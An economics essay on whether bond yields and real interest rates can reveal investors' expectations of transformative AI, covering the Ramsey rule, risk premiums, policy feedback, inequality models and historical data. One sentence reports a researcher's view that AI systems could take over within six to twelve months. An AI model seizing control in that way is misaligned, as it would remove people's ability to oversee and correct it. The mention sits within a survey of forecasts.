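# Can governments use market prices as signals of AI timelines without breaking them?

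## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy or human prospects about as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists often model it as either growth of 30% a year, which doubles an economy in under three years, or human extinction. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which such AI arrives, for example 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045. Some economists argue that investors' own timelines affect what they will pay for long-term bonds and other assets, so an outsider can infer those timelines from prices. Central banks already do something similar for inflation. Governments might want to do it for AI because much of AI policy depends on when transformative AI will arrive, which nobody knows.

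### Forecasts that disagree

A government has to decide when to tighten its rules on AI developers and how quickly to hire people who can test their systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science for policymakers, calls this an "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, officials can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for enough evidence and intervene too late. Governments face the same problem when preparing for job losses. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) notes that slow and uneven adoption may require little more than help for displaced workers, whereas fast and broad automation may require changes to taxation and redistribution that no country has made in peacetime.

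The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives some of the earliest dates. In its November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate that into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three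 months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year, so an official who planned around them would have had to revise those plans repeatedly. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one author's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

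Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the METR evidence concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether automated research leads quickly to AI that beats experts at everything else, which is what people with long timelines doubt. Tadepalli also distrusts the productivity figures behind some estimates of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. OpenAI asked its researchers the more searching question of how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the newest models, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. At the other extreme, the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

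Economists mostly expect something far milder. Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group predicted US growth of 2.5% a year. Yet economists gave an average probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They gave 14% to the rapid scenario alone, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in that scenario, they forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate at which an economy takes about twenty years to double. The experts surveyed disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

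Bond investors care about growth, inflation and whether people will be alive to be repaid. They have no direct stake in whether a machine can replace a researcher. Bond prices could therefore at best help estimate when AI will transform the economy or end human life, and they could fail to respond to a milestone that AI researchers regard as decisive.

One reason to consult market prices is that the people governments usually ask have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that the forecasters with the best record on world events had underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less. In a market, unlike a survey, people have to back their opinions with money, and they lose it if they are wrong. Prices are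 also available almost continuously. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who argue for reading AI timelines from interest rates, call this an "outside view" because it requires no detailed model of how AI will develop, only a general confidence that markets are good at collecting information. They also describe it as one model to weigh among several. Todd's result should temper enthusiasm for this approach, and I would need evidence that investors were not making the same mistake as everyone else.

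### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else at the market price. The buyer of a US Treasury bond lends to the federal government, which promises fixed payments on set dates. The bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity, the date of the last payment. Because the payments are fixed, a lower price means a higher yield.

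Inflation reduces what an ordinary bond's payments can buy. A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. Since 1997 the Treasury has also sold TIPS (Treasury inflation-protected securities), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. On 16 November 2026 the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.12% and the ten-year real yield was 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) puts the real yield at 2.91% on 2 December.

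A simplified inflation-protected bond makes one payment, ten years from now, of whatever sum will then buy what $100 buys today. At a real yield of 2.92% it costs about $75, because $75 growing at 2.92% a year becomes $100 in ten years. If investors become less willing to save and will pay only $56, the promised payment stays the same, but the yield rises by about 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to about 6%. Anyone who bought at $75 has lost a quarter of their money. Standard theory implies that expecting transformative AI should push real yields up in this way.

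### How beliefs get into a price

Someone who thinks a bond is overpriced can sell it, or can go short by borrowing one, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Chow and colleagues mention that Christiano has written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds. Each sale pushes the price down a little and the yield up a little, and purchases by people who disagree do the opposite. The price settles where the two balance, with rich investors having more influence than poor ones. One trader may have noticed a surge in chip orders and another a delay in building power plants, and both facts affect the price even if neither trader knows what the other knows.

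Chow and colleagues give an example from 1954. After the public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461%, while those of companies producing other candidate metals had not moved. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper. In that case somebody already knew what was in the bomb, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Traders can therefore pool only clues and guesses, and they may wait decades to learn who was right.

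The efficient market hypothesis holds, loosely, that a price already incorporates all public information about an asset, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on that information. If the price were plainly too low, people would buy until it no longer was. The hypothesis does not require prices to be correct. Chow and colleagues say that the current price is "almost certainly wrong", but that under the hypothesis no one can tell whether it is too high or too low.

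This is hard to test because an economist needs a model of the right price to call a market price wrong, and if the two differ, either the market or the model may be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama described this joint hypothesis problem in 1970. In the case of AI, if real yields look too low to someone with short timelines, investors may expect AI to take longer, they may be overlooking it, or the supposed link between AI and yields may be mistaken.

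Even in an efficient market, a price can differ from investors' forecasts, because investors care about the circumstances in which they get paid as well as how likely payment is. Imagine a contract that pays $100 if transformative AI makes everyone rich by 2035, which all investors think has a 20% chance of happening. Ignoring interest, the contract is worth $20 on average, but investors might pay only $10 for it today because another $100 would mean little to them if they were already rich. An official who read the price as a probability would get 10%, half of what investors believe. The extra expected return that investors require for bearing this kind of risk is called a risk premium. The problem is worse with extinction, because nobody would pay anything for a contract that paid out only after everyone was dead, however likely they thought that was.

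Central bankers have long had to deal with risk premiums. Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed one in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* (2004). The gap between yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS), which many people treat as investors' forecast of inflation, also includes compensation to holders of ordinary bonds for the risk that inflation will surprise them. The studies Bernanke cited generally put this compensation at 35 to 100 basis points. The gap is 2.2 percentage points on the November figures, so if the compensation were 50 basis points today and nothing else distorted the gap, investors would be expecting inflation of 1.7%. But TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds, so investors want a higher yield on them, which narrows the gap. Both premiums change over time, which makes them hard to subtract.

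The real yield also needs careful interpretation. It rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, and the AI Futures Project published its forecast between those dates. The forecast could have contributed to the rise, but yields would also have risen if investors had wanted more compensation for holding long-term bonds or had come to expect tighter monetary policy. The yield alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed, if at all.

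### Whether a price survives being used

If economists solved these problems and could extract investors' AI timelines from bond prices, they would show that the prices contain this information. A government would still need to know whether the prices would keep containing it once officials acted on the prices, because traders would start to anticipate the officials' actions.

Bank rescues show the difficulty. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, explains it using the work of the finance economists Itay Goldstein, Philip Bond and Edward Simpson Prescott. In the example, investors think a bank's shares are worth $5 without a government rescue and $10 with one, and the regulator plans to step in if the share price is low. Investors who expect a rescue will pay $10, but at that price the regulator cannot tell whether the bank is healthy or investors are counting on help, so it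 may leave a failing bank alone. If investors foresee that, they will pay only $5, but that price would bring the rescue and make the shares worth $10. Neither price is consistent with the regulator's response to it.

Something similar happened during the financial crisis, when shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from $7.07 to $14.13 in one week in July 2008 on hopes of a government rescue. Anyone using the share price to judge the state of the company's loans would have mistaken the prospect of a bailout for good news about the loans. Bernanke had warned of a related "hall of mirrors" in monetary policy, where a central bank tries to do what investors expect while investors try to guess what the central bank will do.

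The problem depends on what the government is likely to do. If investors expect it to take over a failing bank and wipe out the shareholders, the share price falls further and the warning remains visible. With AI, a comparable problem would arise if investors believed that a jump in real yields would lead the government to halt the training of the most powerful systems. They would then expect less growth and less danger, so yields might never jump. If yields did not jump, officials could not tell whether investors thought transformative AI was far away or thought the government would stop it.

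The question of feedback matters only if bond and share prices hold usable information about AI timelines. If they don't, officials who rely on them could still make bad decisions, but there would be no signal for them to destroy.

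## What theory says transformative AI does to interest rates

The argument for reading AI timelines from bond prices starts with how much people want to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect transformative AI soon have little reason to save, whether they think it will make them rich or kill them. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract money, and real interest rates rise. The core of the argument has stayed the same from its first posting in January 2023 through its most recent revision in June 2026.

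### The Ramsey rule

An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists assume that marginal utility, the benefit from spending one more dollar, shrinks as spending grows. Someone who expects to be much richer next year would therefore like to spend more now, by saving less or borrowing against next year's income.

A whole economy cannot do this, because next year's goods do not exist yet. If everybody wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend, the interest rate has to rise until enough people change their minds. The Ramsey rule gives the rate at which borrowing and lending balance:

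r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption (inflation-adjusted spending) over the same period. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is the extra return people want for waiting even if they will be no richer later. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how willing people are to let their spending vary from year to year in return for interest. If σ is low, people strongly prefer steady spending, so only a high interest rate will stop them from borrowing when they expect to be richer later.

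Chow and colleagues set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At 30% growth, a household that spends $100,000 this year is sure of spending $130,000 next year. When σ is 1, marginal utility is inversely proportional to spending, so an extra dollar next year is worth only 77% as much as an extra dollar now. Impatience of 1% lowers that to 76%, so the household will give up a dollar today only if it gets back about $1.31 next year.

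Economists usually put σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2. If σ is 2, growth of 30% gives a rate of 16%, and if σ is 0.5 it gives 61%. The exact figure therefore means little, but even 16% is more than five times what ten-year TIPS yielded at the start of December. (In their original blog post Chow and colleagues wrote the rule as r = ρ + σg. There σ stands for the inverse of the elasticity, so the two versions agree.)

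The yield on a long bond depends on the average growth rate until the bond matures. Suppose everyone were certain that growth would stay at 2% for 25 years and then jump to 30%. Ten-year and twenty-year real yields would stay at 3%, but the thirty-year yield would be about 7.7%, because growth over the thirty years would average 6.7%. An official could roughly date the jump from the maturity at which yields started to climb. Whether the change came suddenly or gradually would matter less, as long as people ended up rich before the bond matured.

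Companies that want to borrow also push interest rates up. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin thinks the money AI companies are raising for data centres, including a bond of about $27 billion from Meta, is probably lifting rates already. This makes rates harder to interpret, because companies would borrow heavily for data centres whether they expected AI to be transformative or merely a large and profitable industry, and investors could not tell from the yield alone which they expected.

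The rule also applies only over long periods. Over a year or two, a central bank can raise real rates because prices and wages adjust slowly, and the higher rates slow growth. This is why Chow and colleagues look at bonds with maturities of ten years or more.

### Why extinction and abundance look the same

Extinction risk gives people another reason not to save. The Ramsey rule is a simplified form of what economists call the Euler equation, which can include the chance of dying:

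1 = β × s × E[u′(C₁)/u′(C₀)] × (1 + r)

In this equation, β measures patience, s is the probability of surviving until next year, and u′(C₀) and u′(C₁) are the marginal utilities of consumption this year and next. E is the average over possible outcomes. If β is 0.99, consumption is flat, and survival is certain, then the real rate is 1%. If everyone thinks humanity has a 5% chance of dying out within the year, s falls to 0.95 and the rate rises to 6.3%. A person who expects only their own death may still save for their children, but extinction would remove that reason to save.

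There is some evidence that people respond to their own life expectancy in this way. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy led them to expect longer lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups were responding to a personal risk that involved a diagnosis or a treatment. Nobody has comparable evidence on how people respond to the risk of human extinction, which most savers may never have considered.

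*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows why bond prices cannot distinguish extinction from limitless abundance. A bond's price depends on how much investors would value a dollar, averaged over all possible futures. A dollar would be worth nothing to them in either outcome, so a 10% chance of either lowers the price by the same amount.

Comparing two bonds that mature on the same day does not help distinguish investors who fear extinction from investors who expect abundance either, because both bonds lose the same proportion of their value and the ratio of their prices does not change. A government would respond very differently to these two expectations, so it would need other evidence, perhaps from shares, to tell them apart.

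Lesser catastrophes have the opposite effect. If AI caused a depression or a war that left people alive but poor, they would badly need the money from their bonds. Investors who feared this would pay more for safe bonds today, and yields would fall. Growing fear of AI could therefore push yields up or down, depending on how severe a catastrophe investors expected.

### How big the signal would be

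The 31% rate applies if everyone is certain of explosive growth. The following calculation, which is mine and not from Chow and colleagues, uses the same reasoning to estimate the rate if investors thought such growth was only possible.

Take a bond that makes a single payment in T years, and suppose there is a probability q that by then an extreme outcome, good or bad, will have made the payment worthless to whoever holds the bond. Investors will pay only for the futures in which the money is still useful, so the price falls by the fraction q. Spread over the life of the bond, this raises the annual yield by

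−ln(1 − q)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 20% chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years takes a fifth off the price of a thirty-year bond, but it adds only 74 basis points to the yield.

| Probability of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Rise in a 30-year yield | Rise in a 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 basis points | 105 basis points |
| 20% | 74 basis points | 223 basis points |
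| 30% | 119 basis points | 357 basis points |
| 50% | 231 basis points | 693 basis points |

These figures are upper limits because a payment cannot be worth less than nothing, as long as investors do not change their minds about what happens if the extreme outcome never comes. Extinction before the bond matured would wipe out the payment's full value, but fast growth would often reduce it by less. If growth jumped from 2% to 30% ten years before maturity, people would be nearly fourteen times as rich by the time the bond paid out. With σ at 1, the payment would be worth about 9% of what it would have been worth otherwise. If the jump came only one year before maturity, the payment would lose only about a fifth of its value.

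The signal is small compared with the ordinary movements of bond yields. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March that long-term real rates had risen by roughly 3.5 percentage points since their low during the COVID pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation. A 50% chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years would raise rates by less than that. An official would need a good estimate of what the thirty-year rate would be without AI before concluding anything from it, and an error of one percentage point in that estimate could hide about a 26% chance of such an outcome.

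Ten-year bonds are more informative about the next ten years. If investors saw a 50% chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 2036, the ten-year yield would be about seven percentage points higher than otherwise. A rise that large would be very hard to miss, but the effect of a small change in probability would be easy to confuse with other news. The ten-year real yield rose by 29 basis points between 6 and 16 November, and an increase in the probability of either outcome from zero to about 3% would have been enough to cause that.

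Halperin accepts that a moderate effect, such as growth of 5% a year, would be hard to detect in interest rates, even though it would be astonishing by recent standards. He thinks growth of 30% would certainly raise rates a lot. The table suggests that they would rise that much only if investors thought such growth quite likely.

### Uncertainty can make people save more

People also save when they are worried, and transformative AI might worry them. Suppose an investor thinks AI is equally likely to triple her spending or to halve it. On average, she expects to spend 75% more than she does today. With σ at 1, however, an extra dollar would be worth a third as much to her as it is today if her spending tripled, and twice as much if it halved. The average is 1.17 times its value today, so she should save more even though she expects to be richer.

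Chow and colleagues include this effect by adding a term to the Ramsey rule. If consumption growth follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. Economists call the extra saving precautionary. With σ at 1, AI that added one percentage point to expected growth would normally add one point to the real rate. To cancel this, it would also have to add 0.02 to the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation in annual growth of about 14 percentage points if growth had been perfectly predictable before. With σ at 0.5, about 10 points would be enough.

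News that raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none always raises the real rate, however unsure people are about which future they will get. Uncertainty therefore undermines the argument only if there is a substantial chance that AI leaves investors alive but worse off. Many people do fear losing their jobs. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin says that some people in San Francisco have cut their saving, while others want to save a lot because they do not know what is coming.

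### Goods that nobody can buy yet

Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates*, objects that growth brings better things to buy as well as more of the same things. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If people expected AI to greatly improve what a dollar could buy, they might save more until then, and interest rates could fall as transformative AI approached.

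In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde whose only consumption good is the horse. Once its people have plenty of horses, another one adds little, so their economists might conclude that wealth beyond a certain point is nearly useless. That would be wrong for a rich person today, who can buy medicines and air travel. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that people may save heavily even if their marginal utility falls steeply within any one period, because new products will raise it again later.

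Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods kept marginal utility high forever, the prospect of AI making everyone rich would not change real interest rates, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them. The same would be true if people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours', because growth that lifted everyone equally would leave nobody feeling richer.

New goods also make growth hard to measure. Trammell explains that statisticians calculate real consumption growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to consumption. A good that did not exist last year has no growth rate to include, so the g in the Ramsey rule could miss the products that people were saving up for.

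Halperin counts this among the two or three best arguments against the thesis but does not think it succeeds. New goods have appeared throughout modern history, yet he and his co-authors find that faster-growing countries tend to have higher real rates. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an online version of Decker's post, similarly argues that new goods have "mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility. Halperin adds that if incomes were growing by 30% a year, people could probably afford the new goods without having saved for them.

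That last reply is strong for most products. If someone's income rises tenfold, new goods would have to make each dollar ten times as useful to cancel the effect. The main exception is medicine that extends life. People might spend almost anything on it, and they would have reason to save if they expected to be unable to afford it even on their future incomes. The historical reply is weaker because no large economy has grown at anything like 30% a year, so past experience cannot show whether AI would produce an unusual number of new goods for each point of growth.

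### Betting on a date after which money is useless

The theory so far describes what happens to interest rates when people in general expect transformative AI. A few well-informed traders can usually move a price before everyone else catches on, so rates might respond sooner, but some critics doubt that traders would move them in this case.

Suppose an investor expects transformative AI in 2032 and shorts thirty-year bonds, betting that yields will rise. If yields move only when AI arrives, she will by then be either dead or so rich that the winnings make little difference to her. She gains only if other people adopt her view while money still matters, but they have the same problem. Just before AI arrives, nobody has a reason to make the bet, so a year earlier nobody can count on later traders to move the price, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. She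 might as well spend her savings instead, but even a billionaire's spending is too small relative to the world's saving to move yields. On this view, yields would rise only once many millions of ordinary savers had changed their plans.

The backward reasoning is less convincing when nobody knows the date and opinions change gradually. If investors raised their probability of an extreme outcome within thirty years from 10% to 30%, the price of a thirty-year bond with a single payment would fall by 22%, and a short seller could take the profit immediately. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that investors could make at least $1 trillion in US Treasury bonds alone if the market was badly wrong about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs a hedge fund built around his views on AI, has said he expects rates to rise as bond traders start to take AI into account.

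Aschenbrenner could still have to wait a long time. Halperin concedes that markets are worse at correcting mistakes when a bet takes years to pay off. Four years before a US presidential election, people with no chance of winning can have surprisingly good odds on prediction markets, because betting against them ties up money until the election. A trader who expects transformative AI soon faces the same problem and can often find a quicker way to profit, such as buying shares in AI chipmakers.

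The objection therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it changes what a low yield means. Yields would still rise if most savers expected transformative AI, but they might barely move if only the best-informed few did. This is a serious weakness for a government that wants early warning, because by the time most savers had changed their plans, officials would hardly need bond prices to know that transformative AI was expected.

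### When the gains are unequal

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one household. But AI might make the owners of AI companies extremely rich while other people lose their jobs, and these two groups would want to do very different things with their savings.

Chow and colleagues answer that prices depend roughly on investors' views weighted by their wealth, so if a small elite expected to become very rich, its wish to spend early would dominate the bond market. They also do not believe that an economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. In an example from Halperin, AI puts most people out of work in the first five years while a few become very rich, and the spending of those few grows rapidly over the next five. The ten-year rate is an average of the two periods, so it would still reflect the rapid growth in the second even if fearful workers held rates down in the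 first.

Their paper also considers people who cannot insure themselves against losing their income. In the simplest such model, the real rate is

r = ρ + g/σ − γ

where γ (gamma) represents the risk facing whoever is keenest to save. Growth raises the rate by as much as before, provided that γ stays the same. If AI made that person's job much less secure, γ would rise, and the rate could fall while the economy grew faster. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built two models in which unequal gains matter, and they give opposite answers.

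*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing to own AI labour. It assumes that when transformative AI arrives, it does all the work that people used to be paid for, and the wages go to whoever controls it. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year at the same time. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns relative to others at that moment, and a parameter λ sets how strongly wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household gets an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labour, and the model is equivalent to that of Chow and colleagues without the possibility of extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

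In Maresca's model, households can save by owning capital, such as machines and buildings, or by lending money through bonds, but only capital counts towards their share of AI labour. Bonds therefore have to pay a higher interest rate to compete with capital. Otherwise, everyone would try to borrow as much as possible to buy capital. Maresca took the probability of transformative AI arriving in each year from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus, and calculated interest rates in the first year after people adopt these beliefs.

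| How much wealth matters | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Very strongly (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

The one-year rate shows the effect of competition most clearly. Growth alone hardly changes it, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year, but competition for AI labour raises it to between 10% and 16%. The Metaculus figures are higher because those forecasts put more probability on AI arriving in the next few years. Most of the increase comes from moving from no competition to shares proportional to wealth, and making shares depend more strongly on wealth adds comparatively little.

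People in this model initially save around 80% of everything the economy produces, although Chow and colleagues expected them to save less. This saving drives down the return on capital, but the rate on bonds stays high because bonds do not help a household gain a larger share. Since every household saves this heavily, none of them increases its share, and all of them have given up consumption without benefit. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

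Maresca admits that saving 80% of output is extreme, and suggests that borrowing limits and differences in people's beliefs would moderate it. The treatment of bonds matters more for reading timelines from yields. If a household could use its Treasury bonds to claim AI labour as easily as its capital, bonds would no longer have to pay extra. Their yield would fall with the return on capital, and the same rush to save would tend to lower interest rates. In reality, a rich person can sell bonds and buy shares in a day, so it is not obvious that bondholders would be at such a disadvantage, unless AI arrived too suddenly for them to switch or share prices had already soared.

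Maresca's 2026 paper considers people who lose out from AI. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. At that growth rate, the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 and ρ at 1% would give an interest rate of 12%. The abstract also reports that the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, grows from 6% to more than 20%. The effect on bond yields is negative but small at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

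In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who depend on wages and hold safe assets may consume less even as total consumption rises, if their labour loses value and they receive none of the gains. They want to save in preparation for this, and they accept a low return in exchange for safety.

Bond yields can fall because some people fear AI will make them poorer, even if it raises total spending. Suppose shareholders and workers each spend $50 now, and AI raises the shareholders' spending to $150 while cutting the workers' to $25. Total spending rises by 75%, but with σ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to the workers as it is today. If the workers set the price of bonds, yields will fall.

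In the 2025 model, everyone is in the same position and bonds are a poor investment because they give no claim on AI labour, so they have to pay higher interest. The 2026 model puts people in different positions, and bonds can pay lower interest because they protect those whom AI will make poorer.

Yields can fall in this way only if something stops the winners from borrowing. Shareholders who expected to be three times as rich would want to spend some of that money now, and could borrow it cheaply from worried workers. Their borrowing would push rates back up, which is essentially what Chow and colleagues mean when they say that the wealthy will dominate the bond market. With an equity premium above 20%, anyone who could borrow at the safe rate and buy shares would expect a large profit. The premium can persist only if the shares are very risky or people cannot borrow enough. Both are plausible,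 since nobody knows which AI companies will survive and banks do not lend freely against wealth that people only hope to have. But the more certain and widely shared the gains from AI appear, the stronger the original argument is.

Even if the winners did set the price, they might prefer to save. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which gains from an AI boom go mainly to rich households, which tend to save a larger share of their income. Their extra savings push interest rates down even if nobody becomes poorer. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and lower the yield that investors require.

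None of these mechanisms changes the effect of extinction risk, which raises real rates in every model that Chow and colleagues review. If AI makes the economy grow, whether rates rise or fall depends on who gains, what they do with the money and whether they can borrow against it. An official who sees yields fall after an AI breakthrough therefore cannot assume that investors now expect transformative AI later. Andrews and Farboodi considered these alternatives because they had found that long-term yields fell around the release of major AI models, when under the Ramsey rule they should have risen.

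## What the level of long-term interest rates shows

### Growth and real rates in past data

The models give different answers about whether AI-driven growth would raise interest rates, but past data can at least show how rates have moved with ordinary growth. Real rates are hard to measure because inflation-linked bonds are recent and, for most of history, nobody recorded how much inflation investors expected. Earlier researchers usually estimated expected inflation with a formula that projected past inflation forward. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West found in 2019, using US data going back mostly to 1890, that real rates were no higher when productivity grew faster. Paul Schmelzing studied government borrowing across seven centuries and found that real rates had drifted down, even though growth had sped up.

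Chow and colleagues blame the measurements. In September 2023, a formula based on past inflation would have predicted US inflation of 3.7% for the next year, because that was the latest figure, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. That one-point difference is as large as the effects researchers are looking for. The risk of government default also affects the data. Schmelzing's real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared they would not be repaid.

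Chow and colleagues used two other measures. For fourteen countries, they took yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a much wider group, they took ordinary ten-year bond yields and subtracted ten-year inflation forecasts, which the firm Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters in 89 countries. They subtracted estimated default risk from both measures and compared the results with the forecasters' growth expectations for the next ten years.

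Each number in the table is the difference in the real rate, in percentage points, associated with one extra percentage point of expected annual growth.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
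| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All sixteen numbers are positive, and fifteen are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels because their estimates of default risk are rough. The numbers for changes average 0.53, so real rates rose by about half a point when forecasters raised expected growth by one point. In the Ramsey rule, that corresponds to a σ of about 1.9.

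Growth expectations account for at most 10% of the variation in real rate changes. The results are also only correlations. In the 2023 draft, a test that would have used patent announcements to isolate cause and effect was unfinished.

Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with the growth that followed in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Their charts have many dots, but the evidence is thinner than it looks because the ten-year periods overlap. The US data run from 1999 to 2022, which is only long enough for two separate decades.

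### From growth of 2% to growth of 30%

If growth jumped from 2% to 30%, the average coefficient of 0.53 would imply a rise in real rates of about 15 percentage points. The smallest coefficient in the table gives 5 points and the largest gives 28. Even a 5-point rise would be obvious, so the data support the limited claim that real rates would be far higher than they are if investors were sure that explosive growth was coming and behaved as they have in the past.

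The coefficients are much less useful when investors think explosive growth is merely possible. A 10% chance of 30% growth for the next ten years adds 2.8 points to expected growth, and multiplying that by the average coefficient gives a 1.5-point rise in the ten-year rate. But a 10% chance of any extreme outcome can raise that rate by at most about 1.05 points. Because the coefficients come from a straight line fitted to ordinary growth rates, they overstate how much a small chance of explosive growth would raise interest rates.

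Chow and colleagues also dropped every case in which forecasters changed their expectations for GDP growth by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to remove noisy observations from volatile periods. They report that the results mostly hold when these cases are included. Still, the main estimates come from revisions less than a fiftieth of the size that transformative AI would require.

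AI-driven growth may also affect wages differently from ordinary growth. Ordinary growth has usually raised wages along with profits, so past data would not reveal the effect in Maresca's 2026 model, where rates fall because AI makes many workers poorer. The data don't cover extinction risk either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report in their original blog post, *AGI and the EMH*, that they found essentially no research on how real rates respond to existential risk.

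### Low rates in January 2023

That post appeared in January 2023, when long-term real rates were low. The US thirty-year real rate dipped below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year, and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that the probability of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years was not high, unless the market was badly wrong. They thought investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less.

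They also fitted a line to the historical data and used it to turn the ten-year real rate, which was 1.6% as well, into a forecast of 2.6% annual growth for the next decade. They warned that this took the statistics "far too seriously".

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) drew a stronger conclusion from the same low rates. It cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023, calling it "utterly at odds" with the arrival of artificial general intelligence within twenty years. But a one-year rate would be about the same whether investors expected such AI in 2040 or never.

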